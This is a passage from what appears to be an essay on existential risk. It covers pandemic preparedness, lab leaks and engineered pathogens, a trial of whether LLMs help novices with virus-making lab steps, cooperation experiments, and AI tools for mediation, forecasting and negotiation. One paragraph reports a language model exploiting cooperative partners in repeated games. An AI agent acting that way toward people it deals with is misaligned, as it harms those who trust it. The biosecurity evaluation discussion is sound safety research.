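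If trust caused the lower infection rates, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections. Raising trust in government to that level would have prevented about 13 per cent. People who trust their neighbours may be more willing to stay at home because they expect their neighbours to do the same, in which case trust would partly solve a coordination problem.

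But a correlation between countries cannot show that trust was the cause. Trusting countries also tend to have less corruption and inequality, and these or other factors might explain their success. Some of the trust may have come from a good response, since pollsters collected some of the answers as late as 2021. The pattern also may not hold among individuals. Trusting people might catch the virus more often than their neighbours if they meet more people.

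The infection figures are also uncertain because they come from models that estimate uncounted cases. They range from 1 infection per thousand people in China to 988 per thousand in Afghanistan. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries had more complete records. A badly prepared country might therefore seem to have done well because it missed most of its cases. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for under-reporting, but such corrections are least reliable where there are few records to correct. In 2023, Ledesma and other colleagues had instead compared countries by deaths above the normal level, adjusting for age and under-reporting, and found that those with higher preparedness scores did have fewer deaths.

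So preparation is probably more useful than the 2022 results suggest, but it does little good if leaders ignore the advice or people don't do what their leaders ask. Trust can also change within a few months. During the Ebola epidemic, Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and look for the sick, which helped rebuild confidence in the government's response.

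These comparisons show little about how much technology was to blame. Air travel, which had grown fourfold since 1990, carried the virus to almost every country within weeks. Because this exposed nearly all countries, air travel explains few of the differences between them. Without it, governments that failed to prepare in February would have had much longer to notice their mistake.

### Laboratories and engineered pathogens

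Research can also start an outbreak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in the year after the epidemic ended, and the Beijing escape infected nine people and killed one. An influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so it had probably been stored in a freezer. Many virologists suspect that a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident released it.

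Nobody has established where COVID-19 came from. The Independent Panel thought in 2021 that the virus had probably come from bats, perhaps through another animal. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said most of the available evidence pointed to animals. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not provided the information it needed. American intelligence agencies disagree with one another, and most have little confidence in their conclusions.

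If the virus came from animals sold at a market, the pandemic began with an old kind of trade, and better rules might have prevented it. If it came from a laboratory, research technology and somebody's carelessness both contributed. The origin matters for preventing the next pandemic, but it does not excuse the delays of February 2020, which were just as harmful either way.

Engineered pathogens threaten humanity more than natural ones do. A natural pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly has fewer chances to spread, although this does not always keep it mild. Someone designing a pathogen does not have to wait for evolution to combine the worst properties, which helps explain why Ord estimates that engineered pandemics pose more than 300 times the existential risk of natural ones. Researchers can also create a dangerous pathogen by mistake. In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way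 to control mice reported that they had made a mouse virus so lethal that it killed even some vaccinated mice.

Governments have already tried to make such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The convention still has no inspectors. Inspection would be difficult because weapons and vaccine laboratories use much of the same equipment, and secrecy makes each side suspect the other.

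Small groups attempting biological attacks have mostly failed for lack of skill. Before Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin, it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but the cult had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. In this case a human limitation protected people, and Nielsen fears AI will remove this protection.

### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI provides the missing skill. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,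 without the usual filters against dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The study mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks, and AI made no clear difference. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

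People with AI did seem to get further before they failed. Their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

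So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they found, a trial of this size would have only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result therefore counts against a very large effect from 2025 models, but not against a moderate one.

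The trial's results are also hard to apply to a real attack for other reasons. Participants were given a working laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to find, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous process. But a terrorist could spend years on the work and might already have some training. Since some people succeeded with the internet alone, a lack of skill does not fully protect against an attack, even without AI.

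The models have also improved since then, and the leading developers have generally become more cautious in their assessments. They say they cannot rule out that newer models would substantially help people trying to make biological weapons, and they have added safeguards for that reason. These companies are assessing their own products, and they rely mostly on written tests and on experts who try to obtain dangerous help. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The 2025 trial shows that written tests may exaggerate a model's usefulness to a novice in the laboratory. The exaggeration may be smaller for a trained biologist who can recognize a wrong answer.

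### Did governments learn?

Governments learned more about making vaccines than about sharing them. In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to make the response to the next pandemic faster and fairer. No country can sign it yet, because negotiators have not finished an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Sixty countries must then ratify the treaty before it comes into force.

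Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and people around the world would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. The Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Poorer countries object that nobody could then tell which companies owed them anything. A country cannot take back a sequence once it has shared it, so it has to secure a promise of benefits beforehand. Companies have reason to fear that contracts would slow research in an emergency.

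A similar dispute led Indonesia to stop sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories in 2007, because it expected companies to use them for vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments settled that dispute in 2011 with a scheme in which companies that use the WHO's influenza samples promise some of their products or technology in return. The settlement took four years, but it suggests that the present dispute can also be resolved.

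Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they were still discussing the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, and that a few delegations saw no reason to rush. They met again in November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

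Even a finished treaty would not cover every country. The United States, long the WHO's largest funder, left the organization in January 2026 and had already withdrawn from the treaty talks. Argentina has also decided to leave. Many of the companies that would make the next vaccines are American, so the treaty will be less effective at distributing them without the United States.

In October 2026 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3. In *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration*, the Friends of the High-Level Meeting on PPPR, a coalition that campaigns for better preparation, welcomes the vote but complains that the text contains few commitments with a number or a date. The declaration acknowledges that the world spends about $15 billion a year too little on preparedness.

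Some critics think governments are learning the wrong lesson. *Pandemic Preparedness*, published by asenseofplacemagazine, sets out the views of Ramesh Thakur, a former United Nations official. He argues that planners exaggerate the likely toll of pandemics and neglect malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, which kill people every year. He also points to the harm that lockdowns did to schoolchildren and the poor. That harm was real, and a plan that ignores it will lose public support. Thakur cites the small number of deaths from outbreaks between 2000 and 2019, but that number is a poor guide to future deaths, because one rare pandemic can kill more people than decades of ordinary outbreaks.

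The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body that the WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018 to assess readiness, concluded in May 2026 that the world "is not safer from pandemics". Its *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) adds that foreign development aid has fallen to levels last seen in 2009. The board recommends a permanent independent monitor, but its own mandate ends this year.

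In the autumn the Independent Panel published a new report on mpox, a disease related to smallpox, and blamed years of neglect for the spread of a virus that scientists had known for decades. A campaign to vaccinate 6.4 million people in Africa fell far short of its target, according to The National's *Global health exposed as deadly viruses continue to spread, report finds* (2026). An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed 5,340 people by 29 October, more than any earlier outbreak except the West African epidemic that had prompted many of the reforms.

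The new United Nations declaration calls for vaccines, tests and treatments to be available within 100 days of a new threat. COVID-19 vaccines took 17 months to reach poorer countries. Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO* reports that mpox vaccines took 24 to 27 months, even though regulators had approved one before the outbreak began.

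## Experiments on how groups reason and cooperate

Experiments can separate one cause from another more easily than comparisons between countries can, because experimenters form the groups themselves. Yang and Sandberg are among those who hope that collective intelligence would protect people against many dangers. Experimental results bear on two claims behind this hope: that groups have a general ability that could be raised, and that people who think better also cooperate better.

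### A single score for a group

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether the same is true of groups. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five.

In their first experiment, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Among other things, the groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and planned a shopping trip. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer.

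The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scores that could explain why results on different tasks rise and fall together. If scores on five tasks were unrelated, each factor would account for about 20 per cent of the variation. If every pair of tasks had the same correlation *r*, the largest factor would account for (1 + 4*r*) ÷ 5. The average correlation was 0.28, which gives 42 per cent. The largest factor actually accounted for 43 per cent, and the next for only 18 per cent.

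The 43 per cent should therefore be compared with 20 per cent, not zero. Chance can also make the largest factor look bigger than it is, and the benchmark that Woolley and colleagues used to allow for this works out at about 28 per cent, well below their result. A second experiment with 152 groups gave almost the same figures, 44 and 20 per cent. Intelligence tests on individuals usually give 30 to 50 per cent for the largest factor.

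Woolley and colleagues called the common score *c*. It correlated at 0.52 with a group's success at checkers, so it accounted for about 27 per cent of the differences in success between groups. The members' average IQ correlated at only 0.18, which could easily be chance in so few groups. In the second experiment, the final task was an architectural design problem. IQ predicted how well people did on it alone, but a group's average IQ did not reliably predict how well the group did.

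Three things correlated with a high *c*, most strongly equal turn-taking in conversation. Among groups that wore badges recording who was speaking, those in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. Groups also scored higher if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups with more women scored higher too, largely because women did better on the eyes test. Motivation, satisfaction and group cohesion made no clear difference.

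These results don't prove that making members take turns would make a group more intelligent. People may share the conversation equally because they all have something useful to add, in which case making a quiet member talk more would not help. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* also reports that the eyes test often produces a ceiling effect, in which too many people score near the top to be distinguished from one another. Woolley and colleagues thought it should be much easier to raise a group's intelligence than a person's, perhaps with better software for working together, but they did not try to raise it in their experiments.

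### Is it only the members' own intelligence?

The largest analysis supports the 2010 result. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. They found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted how groups did on other tasks. The way members worked together best predicted the factor, followed by individual skill and then by who was in the group.

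Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed the 2010 result in 2017, after running three experiments. *High-performing teams*, a later attempt to replicate that result, quotes their finding that average individual IQ "accounted for around 80% of group-IQ differences". If they are right, collective intelligence is mostly the intelligence of the individual members, so anyone who wanted more of it would have to educate, enhance or select people, and better meetings would add little.

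Both sides' percentages depend on which groups are studied, a problem Lewontin also warned about with genes. Individual IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, but the average scores of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only about 9, because high and low scores partly cancel out. IQ therefore has less chance to affect the results in a study of random groups than in one that compares a team of brilliant people with a team of ordinary ones.

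In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data of Woolley and colleagues and argued on statistical grounds that there was not yet enough evidence for a general factor. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé says that one number cannot capture a team's success because it depends on several things, such as leadership, communication and skill at making decisions. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, and the pooled analysis later supported their side with far more data.

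Studies have had mixed results in finding a general factor of collective intelligence in groups that communicate by computer. The LSE Business Review's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes an experiment that found no such factor when groups brainstormed, chose between options, negotiated, and did a complex task that combined all three. But *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports one that accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in face-to-face groups and 41 per cent in groups that could only exchange text.

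The choice of tasks may explain some of this, since groups seem to perform more consistently on well-structured tasks than on open-ended ones. If so, such a score would be less useful for choosing a crisis committee, because a new disease or weapon seldom poses a well-structured problem.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found an average correlation of 0.26 between a group's *c* score and its performance on other group tasks. The score therefore accounts for about 7 per cent of the differences in performance, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 per cent. Most of the studies had not checked whether the members' own IQ would have predicted performance equally well.

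Woolley and Riedl have since revised their account in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025). They analysed a dataset with the same number of studies and groups as the 2021 analysis and found that three factors fitted well, which they identify as collective memory, attention and reasoning. Their model is hierarchical, so it can still have a general ability above the three. But a group with a specific weakness needs a remedy for that weakness. For example, a team that forgets what its members know needs better records, and more turn-taking may not help it.

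It is fairly safe to conclude that groups differ somewhat in general ability. It is less clear that this ability is separate from the members' intelligence, and these studies do not establish how to raise a group's ability. They also leave out conflict almost entirely, because the members of each group shared a goal.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Economists study conflicts of interest with a game called the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police tempt two suspects to betray each other. Each player can cooperate or defect, which means betraying the partner. The nuclear arms race and the fishing fleet described earlier have the same structure.

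In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) used the game to test whether intelligent people cooperate more. Pairs of players earned the following points in each round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

Defecting earns 2 points more if the partner cooperates and 13 more if the partner defects. A player who cares only about their own points will therefore defect in a single round. Two such players get 25 points each when they could have had 48 each by cooperating.

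Repetition changes this, because a partner can punish a defection in the next round. In the main version, each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. If your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game, cooperating throughout earns you 4 × 48 = 192 points on average. Defecting at once earns you 2 extra points in the first round, but your average total is only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125, which is 67 points lower.

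Two days before the game, players took a Raven intelligence test, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. The researchers put high scorers and low scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. Of the roughly 100 players they questioned afterwards, only one or two guessed that intelligence had anything to do with the grouping. Within a session, players played for 45 minutes, with a new anonymous partner for each game.

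Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high scorers cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the low scorers about 40 per cent.

The high scorers cooperated when it benefited them, but as far as the researchers could tell, they were no nicer than the other group. In a questionnaire, the two groups gave similar answers about whether cooperating felt right or made them feel good. When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session.

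The chance of another round probably matters so much because a higher chance makes it worth offering to cooperate with a partner who is less likely to reciprocate. A player who makes the offer risks 13 points, because the partner may always defect. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, the offer is worth making if the partner is at least 16 per cent likely to return cooperation, compared with 38 per cent when the chance of another round is 50 per cent.

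Proto and colleagues traced much of the gap between the groups to mistakes. Low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but ended an arrangement that benefited both players. Psychologists call this goal neglect, which means knowing a rule but failing to apply it. The partner usually retaliated, so even a small lapse led to further losses. In another game, where breaking an arrangement brought no short-term gain, low scorers cooperated as well as high scorers did.

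The researchers also estimated that 44 per cent of the low scorers' play in the last five games followed a strategy of always defecting, compared with less than 5 per cent of the high scorers' play.

The results were more encouraging when high and low scorers played together. Cooperation rose over time in both groups, and their earnings converged. Low scorers seem to have learned from partners who reliably rewarded cooperation and punished defection. A society might therefore benefit from having some able cooperators, without having to make everyone cleverer.

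That benefit may depend on what people know about one another. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were, and cooperation fell. More intelligent players put less trust in partners of lower ability.

The experiment also offers a modest test of moral enhancement. The researchers sorted other players by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. Agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference mostly disappeared by the end. Conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because conscientious people tend to be cautious. These results count somewhat against Persson and Savulescu, who want to make people kinder before making them cleverer. They hardly refute the two, though, because players in this game had a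 selfish reason to cooperate anyway. Persson and Savulescu worry about people who want to do harm, and the most harm a player could do was to take a few of a partner's points.

The experiment compared people who already differed in intelligence and did not test the effect of raising it. The researchers checked that the groups were otherwise similar, but some unmeasured difference might explain part of the gap. All the players were university students, so even the "low" scorers had probably done well at school. The result may not hold for presidents and company heads, who have advisers to stop them from abandoning an agreement by mistake.

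### A shared target

Two players can watch each other closely, but climate change and pandemics involve many parties, and each can hope that the others will pay for protection. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed a game based on this problem in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*.

Six players each received €40. In every one of ten rounds, each player could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, they kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they lost all their savings with a probability that the experimenters announced at the start. A fair share was €20.

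| Chance of losing savings if the group fails | Groups that reached the target | Expected savings of a player who pays nothing and whose group fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

A player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. At a 10 per cent risk, players could expect to do better by keeping their money and taking the chance, so missing the target was not necessarily a failure. At 50 per cent, the two options were worth the same. Success was clearly better for everyone only at 90 per cent, and half the groups facing that risk still missed the target.

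In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders overloading those who mitigate*, Milinski and Innocenti repeated the 90 per cent version with 540 students in 90 groups. This time most groups succeeded, but about 35 per cent of the players paid less than their fair share, usually from the first round. The others mostly made up the difference, since losing everything would have been worse. When four or five of the six players were free riders, the rest could seldom pay enough, though in one group two players gave £40 and £28 to save four free riders.

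The researchers also tested whether small disasters would teach people to prevent a large one. In some groups, everyone lost money early if the fund fell behind schedule. In one version, the losses rose from £1 to £16. Avoiding them cost nothing extra, because the same payments counted towards the final target. Even so, only 12 of the 30 groups in that version avoided every loss, and groups that risked early losses reached the final target no more often than groups that didn't. Free riders carried on as before after seeing the losses. This is worrying for people who expect a minor AI accident or a mild pandemic to frighten the world into action.

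Players also gave much less when the benefits went to other people. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a version in which success was rewarded by planting oak trees, which would mostly help future generations. None of the eleven groups reached the €120 target, and they paid in €57 on average. Seven out of ten groups succeeded in a second version, and four out of ten in a third. Reducing existential risk is more like the oak tree version, since most of the people it would benefit have not been born.

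In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected to happen, even if they came from different cultures. Communication kept the cooperative players from giving up when the fund fell behind, but it did not change the behavior of the committed free riders.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

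All the players in Milinski's game knew the target, but nobody knows exactly how much warming would melt an ice sheet. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how such uncertainty affects cooperation.

Groups of ten students contributed poker chips to prevent a catastrophe. Each player started with €31, including a €20 reserve they could not spend. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip that anyone contributed earned each player €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost €15.

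Suppose first that the group knows it needs exactly 150 chips, and everyone contributes 15. Each player spends €1 on cheap chips and €5 on expensive ones, receives 150 × €0.05 = €7.50, and ends up with €32.50. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95 (€1 minus the lost €0.05 return) but triggers the catastrophe and loses €15, so nobody has a reason to hold back if the others can be trusted to contribute.

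If the threshold could instead be any number from 140 to 160, all equally likely, the group needs 160 chips to be safe. That is 16 from each player, which would leave everyone with €32. But one missing chip now raises the chance of catastrophe by only 5 percentage points. This costs each player an expected €0.75 (5 per cent of €15), while the player who held the chip back saves €0.95. A player who holds back all six expensive chips can therefore expect to gain €1.20. If all ten players do this, the group has only 100 chips, the catastrophe is certain, and each player ends up with €20.

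If the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips, paying is worthwhile for a player who expects the others to pay. If the range is wider, the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The results closely matched this prediction.

| Threshold | Expected loss to a player from one missing chip | Groups that avoided the catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
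|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain, and one group had a small chance | 18% |

Similar students from the same university appeared trustworthy in one version of the experiment and unreliable in another. This suggests that a broken promise reflects the situation as much as the person who made it, which is evidence against blaming coordination failures on a fixed defect in human character.

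It also suggests a specific use for collective intelligence. Better science could narrow the range until cooperation becomes worthwhile, even if people become no kinder. But the range has to narrow drastically. Cutting it from 100 chips to 20 removes four-fifths of the uncertainty, yet no group would have avoided catastrophe even then. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does much less harm, according to earlier work that Barrett and Dannenberg cite.

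A newer and larger experiment partly confirms this. For *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and would lose 90 per cent of their remaining tokens if the group contributed less than a threshold amount. Of the groups that knew the threshold was 150 tokens, 64 per cent reached it, compared with 28 per cent that contributed that much among groups that knew only that it lay between 100 and 200.

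With a lower threshold, averaging 100 tokens, uncertainty made no clear difference to how much people paid. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest this was because their range of possible thresholds was narrower than in earlier experiments of this type. A group that needed 150 tokens had to give up three-quarters of its money, so each player kept 10 tokens if the group succeeded, compared with 4 if they paid nothing and it failed. More than a third of the groups that knew the exact threshold still fell short.

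Some groups began with the lower threshold and learned halfway through that the danger was closer than they had thought. They then contributed much more, but only 28 per cent reached 150 tokens after a vague warning and 36 per cent after a precise one. These rates were not clearly higher than those of groups that had faced the high uncertain threshold from the start. Players had only half the rounds left to catch up, and their contributions in each were capped.

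### From volunteers to governments

The players in these games were mostly students who stood to gain or lose the price of a meal or two. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that nobody can match the numbers in these games to the real costs and dangers of climate change. The success rates therefore cannot serve as forecasts. The direction of an effect, such as the harm that a vague threshold does, may still carry over, because it follows from the incentives and not from the players' age or nationality.

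Unlike the volunteers, governments can write penalties into a treaty, inspect one another and link one agreement to another. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol as an example of what can work when fear of a threshold does not. The chip game had no such penalties, so it probably overstates how hard it is for states to cooperate where penalties are practical.

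In other respects, the experiment makes cooperation look too easy. The ten players had equal wealth, equal costs and no history of war, and they were deciding only for themselves. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) came a little closer to international politics by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. Milinski and Innocenti later reported that representatives who paid too little, and the groups they represented, gained the most, because others made up the shortfall. Voters who notice this have a reason to choose a tough negotiator, even if they would have paid their own share.

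Companies are a better match in one way, since a few firms that deal with one another for years resemble players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But cooperation between the players is not always good for everyone else. Two firms that trust each other may share safety research or fix prices, and the game would score both as cooperation.

The brighter students learned to cooperate by playing repeatedly with partners who could punish them in the next round. Existential risk differs from all these games, however large the sample, because nobody can punish a government or a company after a catastrophe that kills everyone. A rivalry may also end earlier, if one side expects a new weapon or a superintelligence to give it a permanent lead. Its leaders would then face something closer to the game with a low chance of another round, in which the high scorers cooperated hardly more than anyone else.

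## Tests of AI as an aid to group judgement

Since nobody can punish a rival after an existential catastrophe, rivals have to see the danger and reach an agreement beforehand. Some researchers hope that AI can help with both. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose AI tools for judgement, for coordination and for addressing particular risks. They regard rapid AI progress as the greatest source of existential risk, and they want AI's protective uses to arrive before its dangerous ones.

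| Purpose | Tool | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Forecasting system | Rivals who trust its record can plan for the same danger |
| Coordination | Automated negotiator | Each side tells it in confidence what it would accept, and it looks for a deal that suits both |
| Coordination | Treaty inspector | It examines secret sites and reports only whether a country is keeping the treaty |
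| Particular risks | Virus screening | It stops people from ordering the genetic material for a pandemic virus |
| Particular risks | Automated safety research | It looks for ways to control more powerful AI as fast as other AI systems improve |

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that getting a useful tool even a few months sooner could matter. Virus screening, for example, is most useful if suppliers have it before AI can help people design new viruses. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they argue that speeding up a useful tool is easier than slowing down a dangerous one, because anyone can build the useful tool without permission, whereas a halt fails if one developer ignores it. They accept that automated safety research might also speed up AI in general, but expect negotiation software to have little such effect.

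Using the tools may still require consent. A government can act on a better forecast by itself, but an AI inspector is useful only if both sides give it access.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes some of the tools in more detail. One would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine and as accurately as a superforecaster. Another would show a speaker's record of accuracy beside each new claim, and "guardian angels" would warn people who were about to do something they might regret. These are proposed designs, but researchers have tested simpler versions of a few of them.

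### Helping people agree

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that might express the group's common ground, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predictions as if counting votes in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading statements. People then criticize the one they like best, and the system revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes for each question.

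Counting rankings limits the effect of exaggeration. If the system added up strength of feeling instead, one person could block a statement by claiming to hate it a hundred times as much as anyone else liked it.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments, according to The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They approved of the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the machine took seconds rather than several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The preference was modest, though. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of people preferred the machine's statements, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

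Agreement is also a poor measure of judgement, because everyone may accept a vague statement that commits them to nothing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes the critic Volpe's argument that a system built to maximize agreement may undermine the free discussion that Habermas valued. Other critics want people to be able to trace and contest what the system did with their words.

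A newer trial, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), used a task with a correct answer. In it, 138 groups of three had to choose the best candidate for a job from information that the researchers had divided among the members. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose Ann has four strengths that everyone knows about, while Beth has six and each member knows a different two of them. Everyone starts out preferring Ann, four strengths to two, but the group would choose Beth if its members shared what they knew.

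Of the groups with an AI facilitator, 56.5 per cent agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent of the groups without one. The facilitator did not know the right answer and had not seen the candidates' ratings, so it could help only by improving the discussion. A facilitator that can help without seeing confidential information could be valuable to governments, which would be unlikely to share secrets with a company's software. The trial was small, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

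Both systems are limited by how much people are willing to read. According to *Habermolt* (2026), an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. The paper proposes giving each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. That would save time, but people who had not heard the other side's reasons would have less cause to change their own minds.

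The volunteers in these trials had little to lose by agreeing. The hiring groups also shared a goal, so their trial tested a remedy for failures of knowledge. Two armies could endorse the same statement about peace, but each would still want to know whether the other had hidden missiles.

### Forecasting

People who disagree about a danger could settle on a policy more easily if they trusted the same forecaster. A trusted forecast might also reduce the kind of uncertainty that ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game.

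The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, also runs ForecastBench, which continually compares AI models with human forecasters. It uses the Brier score, the square of the gap between a forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, after adjusting for question difficulty, the institute put the average score at 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Models have improved considerably since then, so they may already have caught up.

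Even a model that beat every superforecaster might be unreliable about existential risk. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 1 per cent a year. A forecaster who says 0.1 per cent is wrong by a factor of ten, but their expected Brier score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The gap in Brier score between the superforecasters and the best model was about 250 times as large. Other scoring methods penalise this kind of error more heavily, but they need hundreds of similar events to detect it, and no such set of events exists for human extinction.

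AI forecasts are more likely to help with events that come before a catastrophe and happen often enough to provide a record, such as border clashes or disease outbreaks.

### Bargaining and shared resources

AI agents that bargain for people might cooperate better than people do, but this seems to depend on the agent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarizes a study he did with Alloui-Cros of how language models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models cooperated readily and did very badly against hostile opponents. Google's Gemini exploited partners who cooperated and retaliated against those who did not. Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponents.

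In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave AI agents a version of the fishing problem in which five agents shared a lake, discussed their plans and decided each month how much to catch. The best model kept the stock from collapsing in only about half of the runs. The agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. Current models are far more capable and might manage the lake easily, but Payne's results give no reason to assume that more capable agents will be more cooperative.

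Automated negotiation also has a theoretical limit. Suppose one company would share a safety technique for $20 million or more, and another would pay up to $30 million. A neutral system given both limits could propose a price in between. But if the seller claims to need $28 million and the buyer claims to have only $22 million, the system will find no deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in cases like this, no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal if both sides can lie about their limits, both can walk away, and no outsider subsidizes them.

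A more intelligent negotiator still faces that limit if it depends on what the parties tell it. An AI system that could read both companies' accounts and internal messages might avoid the problem, but the companies would first have to trust whoever built it and agree to give it access.

### AI in nuclear war games

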